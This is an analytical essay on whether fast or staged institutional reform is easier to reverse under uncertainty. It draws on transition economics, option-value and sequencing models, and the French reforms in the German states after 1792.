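# Fast or staged: how speed affects the reversibility of large institutional change under uncertainty

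## The question and the distinctions it needs

Institutions are the standing rules and organisations by which a society runs, such as courts, property law, ministries, banks and schools. They mostly change a little at a time, but sometimes people in power try to remake many of them, as French armies did in parts of Germany after 1792, the American-led occupation did in Japan after 1945, and the first non-communist governments of Eastern Europe did after 1989. Such reformers seldom know how the changes will turn out. They can act quickly and on everything at once, or they can stage the change, which means making it in steps and deciding after each step whether to go on, stop or go back. The choice affects how hard the change will be to undo if it goes badly or a later government dislikes it. Technology developers face a similar choice when they decide whether to release a powerful system all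 at once or in steps.

Economists have debated the speed of reform most fully in relation to the end of central planning. Leszek Balcerowicz, the finance minister behind Poland's 1990 reforms, told Chris Wellisz in *Window of Opportunity* (2017) that a political breakthrough opens a short period of "extraordinary politics", when people accept radical change more readily than usual, and that this period is best used to make many changes very quickly. David Lipton and Jeffrey Sachs, in *Creating a Market Economy in Eastern Europe* (1990), argued that fragile governments can best take strong measures at the start of their term. Both arguments concern getting a reform adopted. According to Arkadiusz Sieroń's *Fast and Furious vs. Slow and Gentle* (2025), a defence of rapid reform, Balcerowicz also thought speed would help keep a reform in place, because people would see a sweeping reform as irreversible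 and change their behaviour accordingly. For example, a factory manager who expects subsidies to return has little reason to reorganise the factory.

Critics of rapid reform largely agreed with its advocates that fast, sweeping change is hard to undo, but they disagreed about whether this was a fault or the purpose. Gérard Roland, in *Ten Years After . . . Transition and Economics* (2001), described a dominant school that wanted to use early political openings to "create irreversibility", and warned that this could lock whole countries into bad outcomes. He admitted that the sketch was schematic and that few researchers would fully recognise themselves in it. Peter Murrell, in *An Antidote to Shock Therapy*, written around 1991, went further, arguing that policy-makers who work from a blueprint of the future society will want irreversible measures because they see a way back only as a temptation.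 Deliberate irreversibility means designing a reform so that successors cannot easily undo it.

The agreed fact itself deserves more suspicion than either camp gave it.

### Speed, comprehensiveness, order and reversibility

The labels "shock therapy" and "gradualism" combine several properties that can vary separately. Roland avoided such labels because they draw attention to speed and little else.

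Speed is the time a change takes from start to completion. Comprehensiveness is how many of a system's main institutions change at about the same time, and a comprehensive reform, or big bang, changes all of them. A reform can have one property without the other, and "big bang" describes when reforms start better than when they finish. Lipton and Sachs called the move to a market economy a "seamless web" in which no part works without the rest, yet they expected the sale of state firms to take many years. Stanley Fischer and Alan Gelb, in *Issues in Socialist Economy Reform* (1990), likewise wanted many connected reforms in place very early but thought they would take years to complete however quickly they began. Even in Poland, as Sieroń points out, inflation fell below 10 per cent only at the end of 1998.

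Change can also be fast and narrow. In early 1991 the countries of the Soviet bloc abruptly dropped the arrangements of the CMEA, the organisation through which they traded with one another. The change was confined to one institution, but it severely damaged trade. Murrell reports that within months governments were arranging barter deals again, including a Soviet-Hungarian swap of 100 million dollars' worth of food and buses for raw materials.

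Sequencing is the order in which the parts of a reform come in. Advocates of fast reform can also have a sequence. Balcerowicz said that the changes should not be sequential, but Lipton and Sachs, who favoured the same package, still gave an order: first end the excess demand that emptied the shops, then free prices and trade (in parallel if possible), then privatise. Gradualists put more weight on order because they hoped that reforms with early and visible benefits would win support for the painful ones.

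Reversibility is the ease with which people can return to the earlier arrangement or something close to it. Slow change is not always reversible. Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone, in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), give the example of the QWERTY keyboard, which an inventor patented for typewriters in 1878 and which has been the most widely used layout for nearly 140 years. Nobody imposed it overnight, yet hardly anybody could replace it now. A fast change can also be easy to reverse, as when a minister issues a decree on Monday and a successor cancels it on Friday with no harm done. Murrell argued that gradual change is easier to reverse because governments can stop a bad policy midstream. That is true only if somebody is watching the results and has the power to stop the policy. A slow reform is not staged if it follows a fixed timetable with no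 point at which anyone decides whether to continue.

### What it takes to undo a change

Repealing a law is often the easy part of undoing a reform. A parliament can vote to restore an abolished ministry, but the vote does not bring back the officials who have found other work, the files, the habits of cooperation with other offices, or the confidence of people who once relied on it. Sales of state property are even harder to reverse, because taking back a factory means compensating the new owners or dispossessing them, and they will resist. Roland reports that some advocates of rapid privatisation counted on new owners to lobby against any reversal.

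Murrell explains why skills are so hard to restore, using a distinction from the philosopher Michael Oakeshott. Technical knowledge consists of explicit rules that can be written in a textbook, while practical knowledge comes only from doing the work, usually alongside others who already do it, and loses much of its value outside the setting where people learned it. A country can copy another's legal code in a week, but the code is of little use without lawyers and judges who know from practice how to apply it. Murrell cites Fischer and Gelb's figure that training a bank examiner in the United States takes five years. He also argued that recreating an institution costs far more than keeping it in "grudging acceptance" that nothing can replace it overnight, and his examples include the barter deals rebuilt in 1991.

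A reform can also be reversed in practice without being repealed, so counting only repeals misses some reversals. This can happen when local notables keep their power and go on running things as before. Daron Acemoglu, Davide Cantoni and colleagues, economists who studied the reforms that revolutionary France imposed on its neighbours, observe that many reforms fail this way soon after they are put into effect.

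Reversal cost is the cost of returning to the earlier arrangement, or close to it. It includes money, time, lost skill, broken trust and political conflict, and it is a matter of degree. Aviel Verbruggen, in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (2013), places reversibility on a scale that runs from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with full irreversibility as the absolute end. In his view, reversibility depends on how long the effects last, the cost of revoking the decision, and whether a substitute exists for whatever the change destroyed. Whether a substitute exists depends on what people want back. A new agency may do as well as the old one if people want its function, but no substitute will satisfy people who want the identical thing, such as a historic town centre.

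Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argue that nobody can be sure a change is irreversible in theory, so they build on Verbruggen to define practically irreversible change. By their definition, a societal change is practically irreversible if no motivated group could reverse it with the will, knowledge and resources available at the time in question. One of their examples is electricity, which people could physically switch off, but the loss of hospitals and trade would very likely kill on a catastrophic scale. Adapted to institutions, the definition is that a change is practically irreversible at a given date if no group that wanted to undo it could restore the old arrangement, or another that does the same job, without more harm or expense than it could bear.

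Reversibility can change over time, since a government may be able to rebuild a dissolved army after a month but not after five years. If nobody reversed a reform, that does not prove that nobody could have, because people may simply have liked it. Sieroń notes that slower reform in Bulgaria, Romania and most of the former Soviet Union often ended in slowdowns or reversals. This is evidence of how often governments turned back, but much weaker evidence of how hard it would have been for a fast reformer to do so. Slow reform also may not have caused the reversals. Roland remarks that some governments in the region wanted to block the transition altogether, and such a government will both move slowly and retreat when it can.

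### Not knowing whether it will work, and not knowing who will lose

The value of being able to reverse a reform depends on what people do not know when it starts. Under aggregate uncertainty, they do not know whether the reform will be good or bad for society as a whole. For example, a town that replaces the traffic lights at its busiest crossing with a roundabout may improve or worsen traffic for everybody, and it will not find out which until cars have used the roundabout for some weeks. Under individual uncertainty, people do not know who will gain and who will lose, even if they know the overall effect. For example, a company that merges two offices may be certain that it will save money and need only ninety of its hundred employees, while no employee knows whether they will be among the ten who lose their jobs.

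In the town, everybody has an interest in keeping the old traffic lights in storage for a while. In the company, management would learn nothing new from a trial period about whether the merger is profitable, but ten people would learn that they have lost, and they may then fight to undo it. Being able to go back protects society against a bad reform in the town's case and exposes a good reform to attack in the company's, which partly explains why sensible people have disagreed about reversibility.

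Roland thought the schools differed fundamentally in their attitude to aggregate uncertainty. Supporters of rapid reform thought the gains were sure, because Western market economies visibly worked and the task was to copy them. Their critics replied that people could know which countries had succeeded without knowing which combination of ingredients had made them succeed, or whether it would work elsewhere. Roland wrote that nobody could tell in advance whether a country was heading for something like West Germany's post-war recovery or the Weimar Republic.

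### Burke, Popper and the problem of entrenched interests

The case for caution is much older than this quarrel. In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), Edmund Burke, a member of the British Parliament, attacked the French assembly's attempt to rebuild the state from the ground up. He argued that tearing down is easier than building, since rage and frenzy "will pull down more in half an hour" than prudence and foresight can build in a hundred years. He thought the faults of an old institution are easy to see, while those of one that has never existed are almost impossible to criticise. In the passage now circulated as *Prudential Statecraft and the True Social Contract*, he also argued that a state's prosperity may depend on obscure causes that look trivial at first, and that government takes more experience than anyone can gain in a lifetime. He therefore demanded "infinite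 caution" before anyone demolishes an edifice that has served society tolerably well for ages. He did not oppose reform, but he thought that preserving and reforming at once was harder and required skill.

The philosopher Karl Popper turned a similar caution into a method in the 1940s. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Karl Popper* describes his contrast between utopian social engineering, which remodels the whole of society on a blueprint, and piecemeal social engineering, which changes one institution at a time to cure a definite ill such as unemployment. The piecemeal reformer tries a change, looks at the effects and adjusts, but the utopian reformer cannot learn this way because when many institutions change together, nobody can tell which change caused which effect. Unintended consequences also grow with the size of the reform, until the planners have to improvise, which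 Popper called "unplanned planning". The two methods can be hard to tell apart, and Popper himself still counted the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal when he wrote about the distinction.

Murrell applied the ideas of Burke, Popper and Oakeshott to Eastern Europe. He argued that a leap to a new design is a bad bet because most possible rearrangements of a society would be worse than the present one. He acknowledged that this holds only if the existing institutions developed with at least some regard for people's welfare. If they are random or hostile to it, the leap may be worth the risk. Many East Europeans thought communist institutions were of that sort. Murrell replied that even a bad institution may do a job for which no replacement is ready, such as keeping state firms' spending in check.

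A more damaging reply is that a government which begins with a small reform may lack the power to make the next one. Burke and Popper largely assume that it will be able to. Václav Klaus, who led the Czechoslovak reforms, did not, and Sieroń quotes him as wanting to deny opponents the time to organise. Lipton and Sachs feared Argentine-style paralysis, in which workers, managers and officials in declining industries combine to frustrate change. A related worry is the partial-reform trap, in which groups that gain from a halfway state block further reform. Murrell conceded that his economic argument left politics out, and that some reformers might see a political need to destroy the old system.

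Acemoglu and colleagues used this point against Burke. They argue that the French changed economic, social and political institutions at the same time, and weakened local elites so much that a return to the old order became largely impossible, even where some of the old rulers came back after 1815. Towns in the reformed territories grew faster in the later nineteenth century. The researchers measured this growth, but they offer the weakening of elites only as a possible explanation for it. That explanation would not by itself justify locking in a reform whose effects were still unknown.

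Roland also objects to the reply, whose defenders tend to say both that reforms work only in combination and that a half-finished reform can last for years. If the first claim is strictly true, he argues, a half-finished reform is unstable and the country must soon complete or reverse it. Reformers who make both claims need to show which groups benefit from the half-finished reform and how they keep it in place.

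### Four questions for every case

How much weight ignorance deserves against obstruction depends on the place and the people in charge, so general argument does not settle it. Asking the same four questions about each case makes the cases comparable.

1. **What did the reformers change, and how fast?** The answer has to cover the starting date and the finishing date of each main part, since a programme that begins everywhere at once may take a decade to complete.
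2. **What did they learn on the way?** Staging has little point if no information arrives between the steps, or if it arrives and nobody acts on it.
3. **What did anyone later reverse, and at what cost?** This includes reversals in practice that left the law untouched, and repeals that failed to bring back what the reform had destroyed.
4. **Who could reverse it?** An occupying army or a ruling party may be a single controlling actor, one body that can set the pace of a change, undo its steps and stop others from acting. Where power lies with several governments or competing firms, one of them may withdraw its own step and find that the others have already taken it.

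## What economic models say about speed, learning and reversal

Economists can calculate the value of being able to reverse a decision, at least in simple cases. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until people know more. Economists first calculated it for decisions about damming wild valleys, where it is easiest to see what the value depends on.

### Keeping a choice open

A dam that floods a valley destroys it permanently, and the people deciding whether to build it seldom know what the valley would have been worth to later generations. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that in some important cases uncertainty about environmental costs lowers the net benefit of such a project, so an efficient policy will generally restrict it to some degree. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in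 Environmental Economics*, gives the simplest version, with two periods and one tract of land. The owner can develop the land now or wait, but cannot undo the development. At the start of the second period, the owner learns how development would turn out.

Suppose that developing the land brings 10 at once, and that its later effect is equally likely to be a gain of 60 or a loss of 40. Developing now is worth 10 plus the average of the two later results, which is also 10, so 20 in all. An owner who waits earns nothing in the first period but then develops only if the news is good, which is worth half of 60, or 30. If the owner could learn nothing by waiting, later development would be worth only the average of 10, and it would be better to build at once. The prospect of information raises the value of waiting from 10 to 30, and the difference of 20 is the option value. In general terms:

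option value = expected value of the better choice, made after the news − value of the choice that looks better on average, made before it

This difference is never negative, because someone who chooses after seeing the result does at least as well on average as someone who chooses before. Fisher notes that the difference does not depend on risk aversion.

Building now can be the better choice even when the option value is positive. If immediate development brought 25 instead of 10, building now would be worth 35, while waiting would still be worth 30. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) made this point in *Quasi-Option Value*, replying to a critic who, they said, had confused the option value, which is never negative, with the net benefit of waiting, which is often negative. Arrow and Fisher had written that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, which one then weighs against the costs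 in the usual way.

The results so far depend on information arriving whether or not anyone builds. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning, as with biological research on the medicinal properties of wild plants, which can go on while the land lies untouched. Under dependent learning, people find out only by acting. An oil company cannot know whether a structure off the California coast holds oil in commercial quantities until it drills. This kind of learning strengthens the case for some development, even when nobody can undo it. How much is enough depends on how quickly the information comes, and the company may learn nearly as much from a few exploratory wells as from a full oil field.

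Economists who write about artificial intelligence disagree on the same point. Gans (2024) studied how fast a society should adopt AI when its harms are uncertain. According to Economic Policy's summary of the study, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, some harms, such as the replacement of workers, are hard to assess without real deployment, so slowing down makes little sense. The argument weakens if nobody can withdraw the technology afterwards. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model a society that learns about the risks over time and find that the best adoption is gradual, typically slow at first and faster later.

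A government learns how an institutional reform will work mostly by starting it, much as an oil company learns what a well holds by drilling. It can study foreign examples for years and still not know how its own managers, judges and voters will respond. It therefore needs a first step that is small enough to undo but large enough to be informative, and such a step may not exist.

### Two reforms, together or one at a time

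Dewatripont and Roland (1995) applied this reasoning to the transition in Eastern Europe in *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*. Grigoriadis outlines the main steps of their model in *Transition*, a set of lecture slides.

A government is considering two complementary reforms, such as freeing prices and privatising firms. Each works well only if the other is also in place. Dewatripont and Roland assume a strong form of complementarity, in which living with only one reform is always worse than paying to undo it. After the first reform, the country must therefore either adopt the second or undo the first.

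The government also faces aggregate uncertainty about the two reforms together. With a big bang, it introduces both at once, everyone sees the joint result, and the country either keeps the reforms or pays the full cost of reversing them. With staging, it introduces one reform first, and the result gives some information about how the whole package will turn out. The government introduces the second reform if that information is good enough; if it is bad, the government reverses the first, which costs less than reversing both.

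The value of staging then has three parts:

value of staging = (1 − δ)P + δB + δq(L − r)

Here δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the later period relative to the first. P is the expected result of living temporarily with half a reform, and it is negative because each half depends on the other. B is the value of the big bang, which is discounted under staging because it arrives later. The last term is the option value of early reversal, where q is the chance of news bad enough to turn back, L is the expected loss from continuing despite that news, and r is the cost of undoing the first reform. Staging is better when this last term outweighs the losses from the partial reform and the delay.

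Suppose a good outcome is worth 100 and the old arrangement is worth zero. A bad outcome means a loss of 100 if the country keeps the reforms, or 80 if it reverses them completely, so it reverses them. Staging the reforms lowers the value of a good outcome by 15, to 85, because of the delay. If the outcome is bad, the government learns this after stage one and reverses the reforms at a loss of 20.

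With a 60 per cent chance of a good outcome, the big bang is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 80 = 28, and staging is worth 0.6 × 85 − 0.4 × 20 = 43. Staging gives up 15 in the good case, or 9 on average, but saves 60 in the bad case, or 24 on average. Its advantage shrinks as a good outcome becomes more likely, because the government is less likely to benefit from being able to reverse the reform with a smaller loss, and more likely to have delayed for nothing. The two options are worth the same when the chance of a good outcome is 80 per cent.

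| Chance of a good outcome | Big bang | Staging | Staging if stage one teaches nothing, or costs 80 to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −26 | 11.5 | −30.5 |
| 60% | 28 | 43 | 19 |
| 80% | 64 | 64 | 52 |
| 90% | 82 | 74.5 | 68.5 |

Dewatripont and Roland also show that staged reforms may be easier to start, as the row for 30 per cent illustrates. The big bang is better than doing nothing only if the chance of success is above about 44 per cent, while staging needs only about 19 per cent. A public that thinks the reform will probably fail may therefore still agree to try the first half.

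This table captures much of the disagreement between the two schools. The advocates of speed whom Roland described thought the gains were sure, which puts them near the bottom row, where waiting is wasteful. Their critics put the odds lower. Neither side could know the true odds, and most reformers can't either. *Primeron Reforms in a Second-Best Ambiguous Environment* (Erbas 2002) treats the lack of reliable probabilities as a further reason to defer some reforms until more information arrives, provided that some of the reforms are uncertain to succeed and the cost of waiting does not outweigh the cost of reversal.

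### How staging loses its advantage

The last column of the table shows staging without its two supports. If the government learns nothing from stage one, it goes ahead on the same odds as before and discovers a bad outcome only when both reforms are in place. Reversal then costs 80, the same as after a big bang. If the outcome is good, the government has still paid for the delay. Staging is therefore worse than the big bang whenever success is possible. The government could instead always turn back after stage one, but it would pay 20 and gain nothing, so it would do better not to start.

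The sums are the same if stage one is informative but costs as much to undo as the whole reform, because a government that learns early that the reform is bad still pays 80 to get out. At 60 per cent, staging comes out ahead only if undoing the first stage costs less than 57.5. A reformer therefore gains little from staging if the state's factories are sold in stage one and the easily repealed laws are left for stage two.

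Stage one can also mislead. The example assumes a perfect test, but half a reform may work badly because the other half is missing. If the government then turns back from a reform that would have succeeded in full, it loses 20 instead of gaining 85. With a 60 per cent chance that the reform is good, staging falls behind the big bang if more than about 24 per cent of good reforms fail the test. Failing to detect bad reforms does much less damage, and staging remains ahead until the test misses more than about 62 per cent of them. Strong complementarity therefore weakens the case for staging by making the interim unpleasant and the evidence from it harder to interpret.

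Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1992), in *The Transition to a Market Economy*, explain how a partial reform can do worse than either the old system or a complete reform. They consider a planned economy, like the Soviet one after 1988, that lets producers sell to private firms at free prices but keeps the price for state firms fixed. Suppose a sawmill has a log worth 30 to a state railway and 15 to a private carpenter, and the state price is 10. The railway gets the log under the old plan, because the planners send it there, and in a free market, because it can outbid the carpenter. In the half-reformed economy, the railway may not pay more than 10, so the sawmill sells to the carpenter for 12, and the log goes to a use worth 15 instead of 30. If this happens with enough goods, total output falls.

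Murphy and colleagues say the model explains much of what followed in the Soviet Union, including the breakdown of coordination between firms, tighter policing of delivery quotas and bans on trading cooperatives. They say it also explains why a similar reform worked in China. Diversion depends on producers being free to neglect the state's orders, so a government that can still enforce deliveries should have less of it. The argument is therefore strongest against partial reform by a weak state. In the worked example, damage from diversion would appear as a larger cost of delay. At 60 per cent, staging remains better than the big bang with a delay cost of up to 40 in the good case, instead of 15.

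### Promises about the next step

The government in the example carries out stage two whenever stage one goes well. Real governments have opponents who may stop them, and a pause between stages gives those opponents a chance to do so. Suppose they can halt a promising reform after stage one, leaving the country with no gain or loss. At 60 per cent, staging is worth 43 if they never succeed, but it falls below the big bang's 28 if their chance of success is above about 29 per cent. If the halt also forces the country to undo stage one at a cost of 20, the threshold drops to about 24 per cent. A government that doubts its survival may therefore have good reason to hurry even when it would learn a great deal by waiting.

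Martinelli and Tommasi (1997), in *Sequencing of Economic Reforms in the Presence of Political Constraints*, examine a country in deadlock because each measure badly hurts some well-organised group. They find that if the government cannot bind itself in advance and the groups can veto measures, only far-reaching reforms have a chance of success, even when such reforms are quite costly.

An example with three groups shows how a promised sequence of reforms can fail. Each group has a privilege, such as a subsidy or a protected market, that is worth 10 to its holders and costs each of the other groups 8. If all three privileges end together, every group loses 10 and gains 16, so each is better off by 6. If the government instead ends them one at a time, the third group has already gained 16 when its turn comes. Giving up its own privilege would leave it with only 6, so it refuses. The second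 group foresees this and also refuses. The first group would then be left with a loss of 10, so it never agrees to begin. All three would accept the sequence if someone could guarantee its completion.

In the subtitle of an earlier version, *Economic reforms and political constraints* (1995), Martinelli and Tommasi called this the time inconsistency of gradual sequencing. A plan is time-inconsistent if its makers will later have reason to abandon it. Martinelli and Tommasi offered the model to explain why several Latin American countries had chosen radical reform. The model assumes that every group has a veto. A ruling party that can overrule the third group doesn't have this problem, and neither does an occupying army, so the argument for speed is weakest where one body controls all the steps, at least until that body leaves. Where several governments or firms each control a step, there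 may be nobody who can give the guarantee.

Dewatripont and Roland agree that the order of reforms matters politically, but they draw a more hopeful conclusion. They argue that the best sequence creates constituencies for further reform. If the first measure benefits a majority but cannot last without the second, those who gained from the first must accept the second or lose their gains. This complementarity makes the interim painful, but it also keeps people from stopping there. In the three-group example, by contrast, the last group could have kept its gains and refused its own sacrifice, so the sequence never began.

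### Voters who do not know whether they will gain

The worked example adds up gains and losses for a whole country, but voters care about their own share. Roland distinguishes ex ante political constraints (opposition that stops a reform from being adopted) from ex post political constraints (opposition that undoes it after adoption). Grigoriadis notes that the two are identical if there is no uncertainty and reversing a reform causes no losses, because the same people would vote against the reform before adoption and for its repeal afterwards. The two constraints differ when individuals are uncertain how the reform will affect them.

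Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, show how a majority can reject a reform it would have wanted to keep. In a version of their example with 100 voters, 40 work in industries that the reform will certainly help. The other 60 work in industries that it will hurt, but 20 of them will move to the other industries and gain too. Each winner gains 0.2 and each loser loses 0.2. After the reform, 60 people are better off and would defend it. Before the vote, however, none of the 60 workers in the hurt industries knows who the 20 will be. Each has a one-in-three chance of gaining, which makes the average loss about 0.067, so all of them vote no and the reform fails by 60 to 40.

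These voters are rational, do not fear risk, and know exactly how many people will gain. The only thing they don't know is whether they will be among them. In the full model, which is about cutting a tariff, workers must pay to prepare for another industry before they can find out how well they would do in it.

The same kind of ignorance can also lead a majority to pass a reform it will regret. In another of Fernandez and Rodrik's examples, 10 of 100 voters are sure to gain 0.3. Of the other 90, 20 will gain 0.3 and 70 will lose 0.067, but none of them knows in advance which group they will be in. Each can expect to gain about 0.015 on average, so everyone votes yes, and 70 end up worse off. Once a reform is in force, voters learn how they have fared and can repeal it. If they reject a reform, they don't find out who would have gained, so they go on rejecting it. This produces a bias towards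 the status quo.

Fernandez and Rodrik thought their model explained a pattern in trade reform. In Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s, authoritarian governments opened trade over the objections of business, which later became the new policy's strongest defender. The cases fit the model but do not rule out other explanations, such as that the firms hurt by the reforms had disappeared.

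The two examples have opposite implications for a reformer who wants to move fast. The reform that voters wrongly reject has to be pushed through at the start, but its beneficiaries then protect it, so the reformer does not need to make it hard to undo. The reform that voters wrongly accept survives only if it is hard to repeal. Its defenders can still say that it does more good than harm, since the winners in the example gain 9 in total and the losers lose about 4.7. But they would be using the difficulty of repeal to hold a majority to something it no longer wants, and the net gain is a weak justification for that unless the winners compensate the losers.

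Ciccone (2001) used Fernandez and Rodrik's trade model to argue that individual uncertainty may help reform more than they allowed. A reform draws people into the activities that benefit from it, and those who have moved will vote to keep it, even if they would have voted against it had they known at the start how they would fare. Moving takes time, so this effect favours a reform that lasts long enough for people to adjust.

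Staging reveals a reform's winners and losers a few at a time, and van Wijnbergen and Willems (2014) point out that early good news can reduce support. Suppose everyone knows that a reform will benefit 60 people out of 100, but not which 60, and that each winner gains as much as each loser loses. Each person has a 60 per cent chance of gaining, so everyone supports the reform. If the first stage then reveals 30 of the winners, only 30 of the other 70 people will gain, and their chance falls to 43 per cent. They now have reason to stop the reform, even though it would still benefit 60 people in total.

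Grigoriadis reports a result that favours the big bang when the only uncertainty is about who will gain. A trial stage then can't provide any information about the package as a whole, so staging at best does as well as the big bang, and only if delay does no harm. At worst, it lets the losers reverse a worthwhile reform. The case for staging in Dewatripont and Roland's model therefore depends on aggregate uncertainty.

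### Reversal costs before and after adoption

Roland drew attention to a trade-off in all these models: high reversal costs make a reform harder to undo but also harder to adopt. A reformer who announces that a reform can't be undone therefore gives doubtful voters a reason to reject it. Suppose that undoing the big bang in the worked example costs 120 instead of 80. The public would then keep a bad reform, because living with it costs only 100. With a 60 per cent chance of success, the big bang is worth 20 instead of 28, and the public should reject it unless its chance of success is above 50 per cent, up from 44 per cent.

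A brief period of unusual public tolerance avoids this problem, which is why Balcerowicz's idea of "extraordinary politics" is so important to the case for speed. Roland, in *The Role of Political Constraints in Transition Strategies*, describes the big bang as a strategy for such periods, when ex ante constraints are weak and fast action can constrain a later government. He adds that gradualists also seek irreversibility, by building support for the next reform at each stage.

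Dewatripont and Roland (1993), in the first version of *The Design of Reform Packages Under Uncertainty*, found that staging may make a reform more durable, contrary to the common belief that staged reforms are easier to undo, because it can draw more investment. The reason is again option value, in this case for private firms. An investor who fears that a reform will collapse has good reason to postpone investing, and Fisher showed that the value of postponing a factory is formally the same as the value of leaving a valley alone for a while.

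Suppose a plant costs 100 to build and will be worth 150 if the reform lasts and 40 if a later government reverses it. Waiting until the outcome is known costs the investor 10 in lost profit. If the reform has a 60 per cent chance of lasting, the expected gain is 6 from building now and 20 from waiting, so the investor waits. If a successful first stage has raised the chance to 90 per cent, the expected gain is 39 from building now and 35 from waiting, so the investor builds. Each new plant has owners and workers who would lose from a return to the old system, so the cost of reversal rises.

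The result holds only in some cases, which is why Dewatripont and Roland write "may". Balcerowicz, by contrast, expected speed to convince people that a reform would last. If investors are convinced, a big bang brings the plants sooner. If they are not, they hold back, and few people have staked anything on the reform by the first election. When staging works as the model describes, reversal becomes expensive only after the first results are in, whereas a big bang that relies on high reversal costs makes it expensive before anyone has seen how the reform performs.

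## French reforms in the German states, 1792 to 1815 and after

The armies France sent into Germany after 1792 could carry out every step of a reform without winning votes or buying off those who stood to lose, but only until they left in 1813 and 1814. Some of the rulers who took over kept French laws for most of a century, while others repealed nearly the same laws within months.

### What the French changed, and how fast

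Before the French invasions, landed nobles dominated the German countryside, and guilds and a few rich families dominated many towns. Guilds decided who could practise a trade and often kept out new techniques. Nobles and clergy were frequently exempt from tax, collected dues from peasants and had their own courts. According to Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues (2011), in *The Consequences of Radical Reform*, the French ended serfdom and noble privilege, opened trades to people outside the guilds, and introduced a civil code that made everyone equal before the law. They think the French mainly wanted to break the power of the old elites, which also made conquered land easier to control, and were not aiming for industrial growth.

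France held the left bank of the Rhine from the winter of 1794–95 and annexed it in 1802. Reform there took about ten years. According to the online appendix to Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues' *The Consequences of Radical Reform*, the guilds ended in 1795, serfdom ended in 1798, French civil law arrived in 1802, and a usable law on buying out feudal dues followed in 1804.

Reform came much faster in the Kingdom of Westphalia, which Napoleon created in 1807 for his brother Jérôme out of Brunswick, Hesse-Kassel and parts of Hanover and Prussia. Its constitution let nobles keep their titles but attached no rights or offices to them (Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues, 2009, an earlier version of *The Consequences of Radical Reform*). The civil code took effect on 1 January 1808, and serfdom ended three weeks later. Decrees against the guilds followed in August 1808 and February 1810, and a law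 on feudal dues in August 1809. The neighbouring Grand Duchy of Berg, another satellite state, carried out a similar programme in about thirteen months.

Much of this was never carried out, especially in the countryside. In Westphalia peasants could free their land only by paying 25 times the yearly dues, and many distrusted the government that made the offer. In Berg the law abolished serfdom without compensation but required payment for other feudal dues, so lords and peasants went to court over which dues counted as part of serfdom. A delegation of peasants travelled to Paris to complain, and Napoleon responded by ordering that all dues be bought out at once, which the peasants could not afford. The French had learned that the law was not working, but instead of fixing it they issued a decree in March 1812 that dismissed the lawsuits and halted land reform altogether.

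Kopsidis and Bromley (2016) report in *The French revolution and German industrialization* that nobles used the civil code itself to redefine their feudal rights as ordinary private property, and that officials in Berg ignored a decree against the lords' commercial privileges. Part of the reform programme had therefore failed in practice before any of the old rulers returned to repeal it.

### What survived after 1815

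The peace settlement gave Prussia most of the Rhineland and gave Bavaria the Palatinate, further south on the left bank. Prussia also received the provinces of Westphalia and Saxony, which are distinct from the kingdoms of the same names. The old dynasties returned in Hanover, Brunswick and Hesse-Kassel.

| Territory | Years of French rule | Ruler after 1815 | French civil code | Serfdom and feudal dues | Guilds |
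|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhineland | 19 | Prussia | Kept until 1900 | Reforms kept | Abolition kept |
| Palatinate | 19 | Bavaria | Kept until 1900 | Reforms kept | Abolition kept |
| Province of Saxony | 6 | Prussia | Replaced by Prussian code, 1815 | Reforms kept | Abolition kept in the formerly French-ruled core |
| Province of Westphalia | 6 | Prussia | Replaced by Prussian code, 1815 | Kept, but partly frozen until 1825 | Abolition mostly kept |
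| Brunswick | 6 | Old dynasty | Repealed 1814 | Repealed 1818, new law 1834 | Restored 1815, abolished 1864 |
| Hesse-Kassel | 6 | Old dynasty | Repealed 1814 | Repealed 1814, new law 1832 | Restored 1816, abolished 1869 |
| Hanover | 3 to 6 | Old dynasty | Repealed 1813 | Repealed 1814, new laws 1831–33 | Restored 1815, abolished 1869 |

Repeal was quick. Hesse-Kassel brought back its old laws on 4 January 1814, eleven weeks after Napoleon's defeat at Leipzig, though guilds returned in only some districts. Repeal mostly hurt people who would have gained from the reforms. Peasants in the three restored states waited between 16 and 19 years for a new land law, and craftsmen outside the guilds waited about half a century for guild requirements to end, based on the dates in the table. Edwards (2021), in *Can Institutional Transplants Work?*, puts the craftsmen's wait in Hanover and Hesse at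 only 20 to 30 years.

The three restored states do not support Acemoglu and colleagues' suggestion that the breadth of the French reforms made a return to the old order largely impossible. They had received the complete package in a very short time, and their rulers repealed most of it. The experience also did not make them reform sooner the second time. Their new land laws date from 1832 to 1834, about the same time as those of the Kingdom of Saxony (1832) and Württemberg (1836), which the French never ruled. They abolished their guilds slightly later than most of the southern states. Kopsidis and Bromley date many of these reforms earlier, but by their dates the restored states still abolished guilds later, on average, than the southern states and the Kingdom of Saxony.

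### Time, new interests or the returning rulers

The length of French rule seems at first to explain the pattern. Kopsidis and Bromley show that territories with 19 years of French rule never suspended a reform, while some of those with three or six years did. They also doubt that such a short occupation could change people's habits. Few people can have arranged their lives around a code in force for six years, which would help to explain why repeal was easy.

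Brunswick, most of Hesse-Kassel and the core of what became the Prussian province of Saxony all belonged to the Kingdom of Westphalia and lived under the same laws for six years. Prussia then kept the land reform and the abolition of the guilds, but the returning dynasties in Brunswick and Hesse-Kassel did not. The difference must come from who ruled afterwards, or from something associated with that.

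Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the restored dynasties needed the old institutions to support their claim to power. Prussia had no such need in the lands it was acquiring, and it had begun similar reforms of its own after Napoleon defeated it in 1806, announcing the end of serfdom in 1807 and opening the trades in 1810. It therefore gave up little by keeping French measures that matched its own policy. In the 2009 version of the study, Acemoglu and colleagues see Prussia's wish to establish its own control as another motive.

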